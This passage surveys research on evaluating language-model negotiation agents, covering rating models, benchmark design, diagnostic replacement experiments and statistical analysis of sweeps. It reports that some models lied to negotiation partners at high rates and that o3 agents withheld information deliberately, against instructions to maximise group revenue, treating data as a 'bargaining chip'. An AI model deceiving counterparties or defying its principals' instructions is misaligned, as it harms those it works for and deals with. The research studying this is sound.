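PieArena's model uses each side's share of the surplus instead of wins and losses, and corrects for the seat:

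expected share = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

*z* = own skill − opponent's skill + speaking-order effect + role effect

If *z* is 0, the expected share is 50%. In the price case, GPT-5's lead of 0.46 over Gemini 2.5 Flash raises the expected share to 61%, and having the better role adds another 0.48 to *z*. Speaking first lowered *z* by 0.16 in that case, so the expected share for a model that opened against an equal was about 46%. Actual shares vary around the expected share according to a *beta distribution*, which covers only values between 0 and 1, and the amount of variation can differ between scenarios.

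Zhu and colleagues tested the model on games left out of the fitting. Its mean squared error was 0.0332, compared with 0.0441 for a Bradley–Terry model based on wins and losses. Without the terms for role and speaking order, the error rose to 0.0397, so much of the improvement came from those terms.

The ratings are based on six games for each ordered pair of models in each of three cases. Across all cases, GPT-5 ranked first and ERNIE 4.5 last, and the gap between their ratings gives GPT-5 an expected share of 64% against ERNIE 4.5. The rankings varied greatly by case. Claude Opus 4.5 ranked first in the cases with several issues but 11th when only the price was negotiated.

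GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus in a property sale against the business-school students. In a job negotiation, for which the students had received extra coaching, it took 46.2%, which was not significantly different from half.

The rating leaves out failed negotiations, and deal rates ranged from 79% for ERNIE 4.5 to 97% for Grok 4.1 Fast. It also does not show how a model earned its share. Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 had almost the same combined rating, but a language model acting as judge put their lie rates at about 40% and 11%. Someone choosing an agent to represent them might care more about that difference than about the rating.

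### Cycles and the choice of opponents

Using a single rating for each agent assumes that if X usually beats Y and Y usually beats Z, then X usually beats Z. Suppose X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each 70% of the time. All three win half their games, so they get equal ratings, and the ratings predict a 50% win rate for every pair, which is off by 20 percentage points.

Suppose the researcher adds a second copy of Z. X now wins 43% of its games on average, Y wins 57% and Z still wins 50%. Y moves to the top and X to the bottom, although none of the models plays differently. Including several versions of one company's model could distort a ranking in this way, so it helps to publish the results for every pair. Smith and colleagues also ranked their agents by three methods besides Elo, including Copeland's, which counts how many rivals each agent beats. The same three agents ranked highest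 under every method.

Both problems matter more when a benchmark keeps adding models. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a continuously running benchmark that had grown to 39 models by November 2026. It covers ten games, including chess, poker and bargaining over books, hats and basketballs. Each pair of models plays the same random starting positions twice, swapping seats the second time. The swap is necessary in games that favor one seat, such as Dark Hex, where players cannot see each other's stones and the first mover won 61.6% of 2,424 games.

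Playing every pair up to its limit would have taken 384,200 games. The benchmark stops a pair's games early once there is more than 95% confidence about which model is stronger. This reduced the total to 147,015 games and the cost from about $3.8 million to $1.4 million. Pairs within 40 rating points of each other played 96% of their allowed games, while pairs at least 500 points apart played about 16%. This method ranks models efficiently, but it cuts games between unequal models, and a study of whether strong negotiators exploit weak ones needs many of those.

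Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest combined rating but ranks last of 39 models in Dots and Boxes, a pencil-and-paper game in which players enclose squares. The combined rating is also a poor guide to bargaining. Claude Opus 5 ranks eighth overall but 30th in bargaining, while Grok 4.20 Reasoning ranks 32nd overall but 10th in bargaining. The bargaining rating doesn't measure how much value the agents created, because two agents that split the best deal evenly and two that fail to agree would both record a draw.

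GPT-5.5's rating fell 27 points as the pool grew from 23 to 39 models, although neither the model nor its scaffold had changed. The ranking was much more stable, and none of the 15 unchanged models moved more than one place relative to the others. Researchers who want to plot ratings against capability should therefore rate every model against the same fixed set of opponents.

### Competing for the same partners

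In all these designs, an agent bargains with the partners it is given, but in many markets it also has to be chosen. The freight market of de Avila-Armenta and colleagues includes this step, because every shipper negotiates with every carrier but ends up with at most one, depending on the prices. Besides language models, the researchers tested nine other negotiators, including programs with fixed rules, programs that calculate the best next offer, and programs that learned by imitation or by trial and error.

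All nine played at the same time on both sides of the market, so no carrier competed with a copy of itself. The balanced market ran for 400 negotiations. The researchers then made one side scarce by removing two of its nine negotiators. They rotated through all 36 possible pairs so that the choice of pair favoured nobody. They compared two negotiators only on days when both were present, and corrected for making 36 comparisons.

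The table shows how often four of the carriers found a partner and their average margin over the standard price, counting days without a match as zero.

| Carrier | Balanced market | Carriers scarce | Shippers scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial-and-error learner | 62%, $90 | 84%, $142 | 16%, $41 |
| Best imitation learner | 79%, $99 | 84%, $112 | 62%, $65 |
| Simpler optimiser | 79%, $80 | 87%, $79 | 76%, $75 |
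| Simplest fixed rules | 93%, −$46 | 93%, −$19 | 94%, −$62 |

The trial-and-error learner beat all eight rivals when carriers were scarce. When shippers were scarce, it rarely found a partner, although it earned about $250 on each deal it made, more than in either of the other markets. It had trained by negotiating with one partner at a time and never had to compete for one. Testing it in isolated pairs would have rewarded the same high prices that drove shippers to its rivals.

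A second version, trained against rivals, found a partner more than 91% of the time in every market when it played a carrier. But when it played a shipper, it earned significantly less than all eight rivals in two of the three markets. The researchers traced this to a mismatch between the information the agent received in training and in the tournament. That is a fault in how they built the agent, so the result doesn't show that training against rivals fails.

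The nine language models, playing under the same protocol, did significantly worse than the two strongest of the other negotiators in 32 of 36 comparisons and significantly better in none. The largest Llama model had the highest average profit of any shipper, but its lead could be due to chance. These were older open models, so the results are weak evidence of how frontier models would do. But they do show that a language model can rank high among language models and still lose to a much simpler program built for the task.

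## Replacing parts of the game to find the cause of failure

To find out why one negotiator earns less than another, a researcher can replace one part of the game with a program that does that part in a known way, keep everything else the same, and measure how much the score changes.

Suppose agents finish a task only if one of them asks for the right document and another sends it. They ask correctly 80% of the time and send the document 50% of the time, so they finish 40% of tasks. If a program that makes no mistakes asks for the document instead, they finish 50%. If such a program sends the document instead, they finish 80%. This group therefore loses more tasks to failures to send than to mistakes in asking. Another model might also finish 40% of tasks but have the opposite problem, and the same two replacements would reveal it.

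### A game in which helping costs nothing

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) applies this method to groups of ten agents, all running on the same model. The game starts with 100 pieces of information, such as a region's market data, divided among the agents. Each agent always has two tasks, each needing four particular pieces. An agent earns $10,000 when it collects all four and submits the task. A public directory shows who holds each piece, and agents can send as many messages as they like.

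An agent that sends a piece keeps a copy, so it loses nothing, and it earns nothing for sending. Every agent's instructions are to maximise the revenue of the whole group. A purely selfish agent would have no reason to send a piece or to refuse, but an agent that followed its instructions would always send it. Withholding a piece can't protect an agent's bargaining position here, whereas in most negotiations it could.

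The researchers compared the models with a scripted policy that asks every holder for each missing piece, sends whatever the others ask for, and submits tasks as soon as they are ready. A task takes two rounds, so over twenty rounds this policy should complete about

10 agents × 2 tasks × 20/2 = 200 tasks

It completed 204 tasks on average, because copies spread through the group and agents sometimes already held what a new task needed. The rules seem to allow more than this, although Yadav and colleagues call it the perfect-play ceiling. If every agent sent all its pieces to everyone in the first round, each could finish two tasks in every later round, for a total of about 380. The percentages below therefore compare the models with a simple, sensible policy, not the best possible one.

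### Automating requests or sharing

In one version of the game, meant to test the agents' willingness to share, a program asks for every missing piece and the agents decide whether to send it. In another, meant to test their competence, a program truthfully answers every request and the agents decide what to ask for and when to submit. The table shows completed tasks as a percentage of the scripted policy's total, averaged over five runs.

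| Model | Ordinary game | Program asks | Program shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| GPT-5 mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 |

OpenAI's o3 did no better when the program made requests on its behalf, but nearly matched the scripted policy when the program handled sharing for it. It could evidently work out what to ask for and submit the results, so the group's main problem was that agents did not send each other what they needed. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always shared, and reached 99% once the program made its requests.

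Refusals add up quickly in this game because each task needs four pieces. When the program made the requests, o3 agents answered 62% of them. If each piece arrived independently with that probability, all four would arrive on the first attempt only 15% of the time.

The replacements also help explain gaps between models. In the ordinary game, o3-mini completed three times as many tasks as the more capable o3. That lead disappeared when the program did the sharing, so it did not come from a better grasp of what to ask for. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Gemini 2.5 Flash by 48 points in the ordinary game and by 63 when the program did the sharing, but by only 13 when the program did the asking, so most of that gap came from asking for pieces. Across all eight models, performance showed no clear relationship with Arena ratings, though eight models are too few to rule one out.

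### Refusal, overload or misunderstanding

Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5 mini withheld information deliberately. The evidence is strongest for o3. Every agent kept private notes, which the researchers searched for phrases about withholding, leverage and putting its own tasks first. They found such phrases in 39% of o3's notes and 8% of GPT-5 mini's, but in none from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent called a piece of sales data "a great bargaining chip".

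Another o3 note suggests a simpler explanation, that some of the withholding may have come from misunderstanding the rules. The agent planned to wait for replies before sending anything "so I can retain what I need", although it would have kept a copy anyway. The published prompt tells agents to "transfer" information and does not mention that the sender keeps it, though an agent could have noticed that the pieces it sent stayed on its own list.

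The evidence suggests that o3-mini was not deliberately refusing to help. The search found withholding language in only 0.1% of its notes, and it answered 95% of requests in the ordinary game. Yet its score fell from 50% to 17% when the program made the requests instead. Better requests alone should not make the group perform worse, so the program must have changed something else.

The likely cause is the number of messages. The program asked every holder for every missing piece in every round, which probably gave the agents far more requests to read. The share of requests that o3-mini answered fell from 95% to 77%, and the share of ready tasks it submitted fell from 95% to 61%. Submitting a ready task requires no help from other agents, so a refusal to share can't explain the second drop. GPT-5 mini's score also halved, even though it answered a larger share of requests than before.

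A fairer replacement would keep the number of messages close to normal, for example by having the program ask only one holder for each piece. Another version could automate only the submission of ready tasks, which would show how much of the loss comes from that step. The two existing versions do not separate submission from asking and sharing.

### Instructions and bonuses

The researchers then tried to fix the failures. One change added a protocol to the prompt that told agents to request everything they need, send what others request, and submit tasks immediately. Another paid the sender $1,000, a tenth of the value of a task, for each piece it shared. The table shows the average number of completed tasks.

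| Model | Ordinary game | With the protocol | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34 | 63 | 100 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 129 | 123 |
| GPT-5 mini | 79 | 157 | 137 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 166 | 137 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12 | 19 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 165 | 163 |

If the diagnosis were right, the protocol would mainly help models that lacked competence, and the bonus would mainly help those that were unwilling to share. The result for o3 fits this prediction, since the bonus nearly tripled its output. But GPT-5 mini gained more from the protocol than from the bonus, even though it did almost perfectly when the program shared, which suggests that it lacked willingness rather than competence. The protocol also tells agents to share, so it can change their willingness as well as their technique.

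A third change hid the other agents' earnings, since seeing them might have encouraged the agents to compete. Output rose by 29% for o3-mini and 114% for GPT-4.1 mini, and fell by 15% for Claude Sonnet 4, though that drop could be due to chance. The change also removed public system messages and the agents' own earlier notes, so the shorter prompt could explain the gains just as well as reduced rivalry.

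Yadav and colleagues also doubled the group to 20 agents, which raised the scripted policy's total to 400. As a share of the scripted policy's total for each group size, o3 stayed at about 18%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 65% to 51% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 79% to 73%. Yadav and colleagues did not repeat the replacements with 20 agents, so it is unclear whether the larger groups failed at asking, sharing or submitting.

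### A scripted opponent with a hidden type

In that game, each agent still depends on nine copies of itself. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes this dependence by scripting the whole opponent. In TERMS-Bench, its price-bargaining benchmark, every model faces the same program, whose hidden *type* consists of the worst price it will accept, its urgency to reach a deal, and its stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive).

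The type determines how the opponent bargains. Apart from some random noise, each new price follows the rule

next price = last price − rate × (last price − worst acceptable price)

A neutral seller with medium urgency starts with a concession rate of 0.26. If it asks for 100 and its minimum is 60, its next two prices are about 90 and 82. Urgent sellers concede faster. Sellers slow down when the buyer makes large concessions, and aggressive sellers do so most. Holding firm generally makes a conciliatory opponent more likely to accept an offer and an aggressive one less likely, so an agent can earn more if it works out which type it is facing.

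The program chooses the opponent's moves, and then a language model, GPT-5.2, puts them into words. The researchers can therefore change what the opponent reveals in its messages without changing how it sets prices, and they use this to create six families of opponent.

| Family | What mainly drives its prices | What its messages show |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | Its hidden type | Its stance |
| Taciturn | Its hidden type | Nothing useful |
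| Expressive | The agent's recent offers | Its stance |
| Strategic | The agent's recent offers | Nothing useful |
| Stochastic | A mixture, with a lot of noise | Its stance, unreliably |
| Adversarial | The agent's recent offers, usually with an aggressive stance | Constant pressure |

Thirteen models played the same 1,800 episodes, 100 for each combination of family and situation. The three situations were a possible deal, a possible deal with an opponent more urgent than usual, and no deal that could suit both sides. Each model was the buyer in half of the episodes and moved first in half.

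Comparing Candid with Taciturn and Expressive with Strategic isolates the effect of the messages. All 13 models captured less of the surplus when the messages revealed something useful, by 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points. The drop was clear for nine of the models but could be due to chance for the other four. An agent should do at least as well with such messages, because it could ignore them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that friendly messages led the agents to concede too much.

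GPT-4o mini also did worse than a simple program that gave up 30% of the remaining distance to its own limit with each offer. The model captured 19% of the available surplus, and the program captured 39%. The other twelve models all captured at least 52%.

### Dividing the gap to the best policy

Because the researchers know exactly how the opponent works, they can calculate the policy that does best against it on average. They work backwards from the last round, choosing the action with the highest expected payoff at each step. This reference policy isn't given the opponent's type, but it calculates the correct probability of each type from all the opponent's actions so far.

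The researchers then measured four scores:

- *A*, the model playing normally
- *P*, the model with a summary of the correct probabilities in every round
- *R*, the model when it knows the opponent's actual type
- *B*, the reference policy.

These divide the gap between the model and the reference policy into three parts:

inference = *P* − *A*

uncertainty = *R* − *P*

control = *B* − *R*

The inference part is meant to measure how much the model loses by misjudging its opponent. The uncertainty part is meant to measure how much it loses because even correct probabilities leave some doubt about the opponent's type. The control part is meant to measure how much it loses by playing badly when it knows the type. The table shows each part as a percentage of the model's gap, and the last column is the sum of the uncertainty and control parts.

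| Model | Inference | Uncertainty | Control | Left after correct probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 | 130 | −31 | 99 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18 | 53 | 29 | 82 |
| Grok 4.20 | 18 | 82 | 0 | 82 |
| GPT-4o mini | −6 | 8 | 98 | 106 |

GPT-4o mini played badly even when it knew the opponent's type. For the other three models, uncertainty is the largest part of the gap, but this doesn't mean they mostly lacked information, because the reference policy doesn't know the type either. It earns much more using the same probabilities that the model received in condition *P*. The last column is therefore the fairest comparison, and it shows that at least 82% of each model's gap came from failing to act well on information it had.

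The negative figure for Claude Opus 4.7 has a similar explanation. When it knew the opponent's type, it outscored a reference policy that didn't. The reference policy also uses rounded prices and types, which may lower its score. Suppose the best policy earns 8 points without knowing the type and 10 when it knows it. A model that knows the type and earns 8 would have a control loss of zero, although it could have earned 2 points more. Measuring the loss against a second reference policy that knows the type would count those 2 points.

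Results from all 13 models also suggest that good inference about an opponent isn't enough to capture the most surplus. Grok 4.20 estimated its opponent's type most accurately but ranked ninth by surplus captured. The frontier models' estimates did not become more accurate over the ten rounds of bargaining.

### Knowing what the partner wants

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* finds the same weakness when both sides are language models. In its car-purchase game, the researchers gave the buyer, the seller, both or neither a ranked summary of the other side's preferences. They ran 100 games in each condition with Qwen3-235B, then repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1. If the agents' main problem were working out what their partner wanted, this summary should have helped whichever side received it.

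Giving only the seller a summary of what the buyer wanted did not raise the seller's payoff with either model, whether failed negotiations were left out or counted as zero. In completed deals, the Qwen seller's average payoff fell from 0.446 to 0.402, which could be due to chance. The buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719, a clear gain that was almost the same size with DeepSeek. The Qwen pairs also failed to agree more often, in 22% of games instead of 13%. If each failure counts as zero, the Qwen seller's payoff falls further, from 0.39 to 0.31, and the buyer's gain disappears, though DeepSeek buyers still gain.

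The agents had taken in the information. The researchers used a language model to extract each agent's beliefs about its partner from its written reasoning, and by the middle of the negotiation, more than 70% of the informed buyers' stated beliefs were correct. This is limited evidence of insight, because the summary in those buyers' prompts contained the answers. But agents without the summary also did better than chance.

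The problem appeared in the offers. When agents moved towards what they thought their partner wanted, they usually got little or nothing in return on their own priorities. When only one side was informed, that side tended to get the least back for its concessions. Sellers often gave up their preferred model or interior without getting a higher price. The prompt had told informed agents to use the other side's priorities as leverage and never to give them away for free, so a lack of advice doesn't explain this. But it also stressed the importance of reaching a deal, which may have encouraged them to give in.

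One example shows why the template for planning explicit trades did not help. A buyer offered a 15% down payment in exchange for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller then offered accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000. Each proposal was reasonable by itself, but the seller's cancelled the exchange the buyer had just proposed.

The final price correlated much more strongly with the first price anyone mentioned than with how much either side cared about price. This looks like anchoring, but the correlation can't prove it, since the first price may reflect other things about the game. Having a program set the first price at random would test this directly.

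### When the parts do not add up

In the document example, automating the asking first adds 10 points, and then automating the sending adds 50. In the reverse order, automating the sending adds 40 points and automating the asking adds 20. The gain from automating the asking depends on the order because a better request is useful only if somebody answers it.

The parts into which TERMS-Bench divides the gap always add up to the whole, but only because it makes the changes in a fixed order. Yadav and colleagues automated each side separately, which makes it possible to check whether the separate gains add up to the gap. For DeepSeek-R1, the two gains total about 54 points, almost exactly its gap to the scripted policy. For o3-mini, they total 9 points of a 50-point gap, because automating the requests made its performance worse.

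When the program did the asking for GPT-4.1 mini, it closed 24 points of the 94-point gap, and when it did the sharing, it closed 9. The two problems may compound each other, but the scripted policy also submits every ready task, whereas GPT-4.1 mini submitted only 11% of them in the ordinary game. The rest of the gap may therefore come from failing to submit tasks, which neither replacement addressed.

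Researchers can deal with this by testing every combination of replacements and reporting the range of effects for each part. This takes four versions of the game for two parts and eight for three. A solo test, like the one Yao, Zou and Hawkins used to choose their scenarios, takes less work but can't show how an agent's skills combine with its partner's behaviour.

### What a script leaves out

A scripted opponent makes failures easier to trace, but an agent may fail against the script and succeed against a person, or the reverse. In TERMS-Bench, the opponent's decisions depend on prices, time and its hidden type, not on what the agent says. The benchmark therefore can't reward an agent for persuading its opponent, explaining a constraint or building trust. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues based the script on bargaining research but say it is not a model of human behaviour.

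Eleven of the models were also run with price data for 831 Amazon products to test whether the results depended on the artificial prices. The models' ranking by surplus captured stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.90. This is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on one set of prices, but the opponent still followed the same script, so the test doesn't show how the models would rank against real buyers and sellers.

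The reference policy is also calculated for only one set of rules about when the opponent concedes, accepts or walks away. It sees the opponent's tone and posture directly, while the models have to infer them from the opponent's messages. If the script rewarded quick concessions instead of exploiting them, the best policy would change, and a model that now looks weak might come close to it. Running the models against several scripts with different rules would show which weaknesses persist. There is already some evidence that the failure to use information does, because it appears both against this script and in the car negotiations between language models.

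## Laying out the sweep and analysing it

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a stronger model earns more for its owner, and whether the answer depends on the number of agents and how far their interests conflict. A full sweep could use five models as five capability levels, groups of 2, 4, 7 and 10 agents, and three levels of competition. This gives

5 × 4 × 3 = 60 cells

where a *cell* is one combination of settings. With 20 scenarios in each cell and two seatings of each scenario, the sweep takes 60 × 20 × 2 = 2,400 games.

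Only the focal agent's model changes. Its partners all run on a sixth model, so the focal agent never negotiates with a copy of itself. For each scenario, a program picks two seats at random, and each tested model plays both. The program controls the degree of competition by setting the rescaled compatibility ratio to 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. It avoids 0 because every full division would then be equally efficient.

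A scenario has to change as the group grows, because each added agent needs its own list of private values. The program therefore makes 12 versions of each scenario, one for each combination of group size and competition level, and all five models play the same 240 versions. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) likewise used the same landscapes for all the language models and statistical optimisers it compared, so that none could gain an advantage by drawing easier ones.

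Shared scenarios also make comparisons between models more precise. If two models' average scores each have a standard error of 3 points, the difference between them has a standard error of 4.2 points when they play different scenarios. If they play the same ones and their scores correlate at 0.5, the standard error is

√(3² + 3² − 2 × 3 × 3 × 0.5) = 3 points

Miller (2024) gives this formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* and calls the gain in precision "free" because it takes no extra runs.

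### Changing one setting at a time

Starting from one cell and changing one setting at a time would need only 10 cells, but it could give the wrong answer. The table shows joint efficiency in an invented example.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 agents | 90% | 92% |
| 10 agents | 60% | 85% |

Starting from two agents and the weaker model, the researcher would find that switching to the stronger model adds 2 points and increasing the group to ten subtracts 30. Adding these effects predicts 62% for the stronger model in a group of ten, but the true figure is 85%. The researcher would never test that combination, and would conclude that capability hardly matters. An *interaction* occurs when the effect of one setting depends on another. Here, the stronger model adds 25 points in a group of ten but only 2 with two agents, so the interaction is 25 − 2 = 23 points.

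Detecting an interaction takes more data than detecting an average effect. In a balanced sweep with two levels of each setting, the difference between two gains has twice the standard error of the average gain, so detecting an interaction as large as the average gain takes four times as many games.

### Cutting the cost of large groups

If each agent speaks once per round for ten rounds and reads the whole conversation, the ten-agent games account for 59% of the messages agents read. The researcher could run groups of ten with only the weakest, middle and strongest models, and only at the lowest and highest levels of competition. That leaves 6 of the 15 ten-agent cells and cuts total reading by 36%. The remaining cells include the extremes, which are the most informative about interactions, and the middle model, which makes it possible to detect a rise followed by a fall as capability increases.

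The researcher should not save money by using only cheap models in large groups, because group size and capability would then change together and no later analysis could fully separate their effects.

A *fractional factorial design* also reduces the number of runs, by testing only a chosen part of all the combinations. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) tested five changes to the training of small language models. It coded each change as +1 when on and −1 when off, then ran the 16 of 32 combinations whose five codes multiply to +1. This design separates the effects of individual changes and pairs of changes from one another, but it can't separate a pair's effect from the joint effect of the other three changes, which researchers usually expect to be small.

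The same method fails when the sweep varies only three settings. In the four combinations whose codes multiply to +1, the code for capability always equals the product of the codes for group size and competition, so a capability effect would look the same as an interaction between those two settings. Halving the design makes more sense if the sweep also varies other settings, such as the prompt and the reasoning budget.

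A fraction can also leave out the most interesting combination. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) ran 8 of the 16 combinations of four components, then added the missing combination with the best predicted performance. Some researchers use a fraction only as a first stage. In the ENACT experiment, which appears in *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026), 638 clinicians, managers and audit staff saw 32 of the 64 combinations of six changes to the feedback they received. The aim was to discard changes that clearly did not work before testing the rest in practice.

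### The regression

A regression estimates all the effects at once. For this sweep it could be

score = *b*₀ + *b*₁*C* + *b*₂*G* + *b*₃*K* + *b*₄*CG* + *b*₅*CK* + *b*₆*GK* + scenario + seat + provider + model + error

*C* is capability, in hundreds of Arena points above or below the middle model. *G* is group size, in doublings from four agents, so it is −1 for two agents and 1.32 for ten. *K* is the degree of competition, coded as −1 for low, 0 for medium and 1 for high.

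| Coefficient | Question it answers | What mainly limits its precision |
|---|---|---|
| *b*₁ | What are 100 extra Arena points worth with four agents and medium competition? | Number of models |
| *b*₂ | What does doubling the group do for the middle model at medium competition? | Number of scenarios |
| *b*₃ | What does more competition do for the middle model with four agents? | Number of scenarios |
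| *b*₄ | Does capability matter more in larger groups? | Number of models |
| *b*₅ | Does capability matter more under competition? | Number of models |
| *b*₆ | Does competition do more harm in larger groups? | Number of scenarios |

The benefit of 100 extra Arena points is *b*₁ + *b*₄*G* + *b*₅*K*, so it depends on group size and competition. If *b*₁ is 4, *b*₄ is −1.5 and *b*₅ is −2, the benefit is 7.5 points for a pair under low competition and about zero for a group of ten under high competition. *b*₁ also depends on where the researcher sets the zero points of *G* and *K*. Counting doublings from two agents instead of four would raise it from 4 to 5.5 without changing any prediction. Any report of "the effect of capability" should therefore include the group size and level of competition to which it applies.

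The researcher should fit the regression once to joint efficiency and once to the focal agent's exploitation index. A positive *b*₁ for the index and a *b*₁ near zero for efficiency would mean that stronger models take more for themselves without increasing the total gains.

The scenario and seat terms remove differences in difficulty. The provider term accounts for the possibility that one company's models share a bargaining style. If all five models came from different companies, the provider terms would absorb every difference between the models, and the effect of capability could not be estimated. At least one company therefore has to supply several models.

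The model term allows each model to do better or worse than its capability predicts. It should be a *random effect*, which treats these departures as draws from a common distribution, because a separate free term for each model would also absorb the capability effect. Models may respond differently to group size and competition, so those responses need random effects too.

### Deal rates and their logarithms

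An interaction can disappear when the researcher changes the scale used to measure the outcome. In a hypothetical example, a stronger model raises the deal rate by 10 percentage points in pairs and by 5 in groups of ten.

| Agents | Weaker model | Stronger model | Gain in points | Ratio of deal rates | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 90% | 10 | 1.125 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 40% | 45% | 5 | 1.125 | 1.23 |

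Measured in percentage points, higher capability raises the deal rate twice as much for pairs as for larger groups. The relative increase is 12.5% in both cases, so the logarithm of the deal rate rises by the same 0.118 and the interaction on that scale is zero. The interaction is not zero in logistic regression, which models the logarithm of the odds (the number of deals per failure).

If the stronger model's deal rate in groups of ten were instead 50%, the gain would be 10 points at both group sizes, so the interaction in points would be zero. On the logarithmic scale, however, capability would seem to help large groups more.

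The best of these scales depends on the purpose. Researchers who want to know how many extra deals an upgrade will bring should use points. If they think each agent has a separate chance of blocking a deal, they have reason to use logarithms, because separate chances multiply. They should choose a scale before seeing the results and report the others as a check. Yang and Shi did this when they tested whether teams help weak agents more than strong ones. Their estimate had the same sign in points, in log-odds and as a relative change, and its interval included zero on all three.

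An interaction is more robust if it reverses the ranking of the models. If the stronger model has the higher deal rate in pairs but the lower one in groups of ten, the interaction remains under any change of scale that preserves the order of the rates.

### Ceilings and floors

Scores near 100% leave little room for a stronger model to do better. Suppose two models reach 97% and 99% efficiency in pairs, but 60% and 80% in groups of ten. Measured in percentage points, capability seems to matter ten times as much in the larger groups, but the stronger model removes two-thirds of the weaker model's shortfall from 100% in pairs and only half of it in groups of ten. Scores near the minimum also hide differences between models, as in Andric's games with the plain prompt, where almost no game ended in agreement.

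A short pilot with the weakest and strongest models, on scenarios that the main sweep won't use, can show whether the game is too easy or too hard. The researcher should also report how many games in each cell reached the highest or lowest possible score.

Ordinary error bars fail at these extremes. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using the usual formula, which relies on the central limit theorem, when a test has fewer than a few hundred data points. If an agent reaches a deal in 20 out of 20 games, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as though the true rate were certainly 100%. An exact calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of 83% to 100%.

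### Counting models instead of games

A claim about capability is a claim about models in general, so its sample size is the number of models. The sweep has 2,400 games but only five models. Suppose equally capable models typically differ by 8 points because of style or training, and a single game varies by 25 points around its model's average. With 480 games per model, the variance of a model's average is

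8² + 25²/480 = 64 + 1.3

Doubling the number of games would remove only half of the 1.3. Using ten models and ten scenarios would be much better. That design also takes 2,400 games, but it roughly halves the variance of the capability estimate and allows two providers at each capability level.

The correlation of 0.16 between Arena rating and performance that Yadav and colleagues found with eight models shows how little a small sample can settle. To calculate a 95% interval for a correlation *r* across *n* models, one first converts it to

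*z* = ½ × ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(*n* − 3). Here *z* is 0.161 and its standard error is 0.447. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction and converting back gives an interval from −0.61 to 0.78.

| Number of models | 95% interval around a correlation of 0.16 |
|---|---|
| 8 | −0.61 to 0.78 |
| 20 | −0.30 to 0.56 |
| 50 | −0.12 to 0.42 |

The result for eight models is therefore compatible with stronger models doing much worse, much better or about the same. It is evidence only against a nearly perfect relationship. With eight models, a correlation must reach about 0.71 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. A study would need about 29 models for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5. Both requirements are higher if several models come from one family, since related models are not independent examples.

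Power calculations often leave out variation between experimental conditions. Yang and Shi simulated their study in advance and estimated a 94% chance of detecting a slope of −0.30 with 18 combinations of model and task type, but the simulation included only the randomness of individual tasks. In the real results, the combinations varied around the fitted line 18.6 times as much as that randomness could explain, so the 95% interval for the slope ran from −1.51 to 0.68.

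When a sweep includes only a few models, one of them can produce the average effect. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) tested whether the size of the payoffs changes how often agents cooperate. The average effect across its five main models was significant, and it lost significance when the analysis left out Grok 4.20. Each of the other four models still responded to the size of the payoffs, but the models responded in different ways, and the average described none of them well.

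### Games and agents that are not independent

The 2,400 games produce 13,800 individual payoffs, but payoffs from the same game are not independent. When one agent gets an item, another goes without it, and a single bad proposal can lower everyone's score.

*Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) put eight copies of one model through 30 rounds of conversation about a public budget. Before and after, the copies filled in a personality questionnaire unrelated to the budget. Summed over five traits, their answers changed by about 0.9 points more than those of copies with the same instructions and no conversation. Copies that wrote the same number of messages alone changed by about 0.7 points more than the silent ones, so much of the effect may not be social. The difference between talking and writing alone could be due to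 chance.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that researchers should count each interacting group as one result. This is sound advice for negotiations even if the questionnaire effect turns out to be small, because the agents' payoffs depend on one another. Researchers can follow it by using *clustered* standard errors, which allow results from the same group to be correlated. *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a study of people who negotiated in groups with AI help, clusters its errors by negotiation group for this reason.

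Clustering can make standard errors much larger. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error three times the ordinary one. When Kim and colleagues clustered their 260 configurations by benchmark, some standard errors grew by a factor of up to 2.9.

Standard errors for the capability coefficients should be clustered by model. In the example above, treating the 480 games as independent gives a model's average a standard error of 1.1 points, while allowing for differences between equally capable models raises it to 8.1. But the usual clustering formula is unreliable with few clusters and tends to make intervals too narrow. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined eight studies, a small-sample correction widened one interval from [−0.30, −0.09] to [−0.33, −0.06].

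With five models, a simpler check is to average each model's results across its games and fit a line through the five averages. The 95% interval for the slope then extends 3.18 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96, because five points provide little information about a slope.

Very small samples can make significance impossible. In one check, Zheng and colleagues compared three runs with three others. There are 20 ways to divide six runs into two labelled sets of three, so even if every run in one set scores higher than every run in the other, the two-sided *p*-value is 2/20 = 0.10.

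### Dividing the variation between settings

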